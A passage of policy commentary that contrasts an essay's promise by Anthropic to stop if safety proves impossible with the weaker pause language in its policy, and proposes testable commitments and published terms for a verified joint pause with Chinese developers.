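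The essay's promise to stop if safety proves impossible is stronger than anything in Anthropic's policy, which commits the company only to consider a pause in cases that its other commitments do not cover. The two are consistent, but the essay binds Anthropic less than the policy does, and since February even the policy has offered limited assurance. The promise also depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they have strong reasons to keep believing they can succeed.

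Anthropic could turn both statements into commitments that others could test. It could add to its policy the promise to stop, the evidence that would change its mind, and the outside body that would judge that evidence. It could also publish its terms for joining a pause with Chinese developers: which companies would have to take part, how inspectors would check their data centres, and how long the pause would last. China might refuse, but people would then know that its refusal, not Anthropic's reluctance, had prevented the pause.
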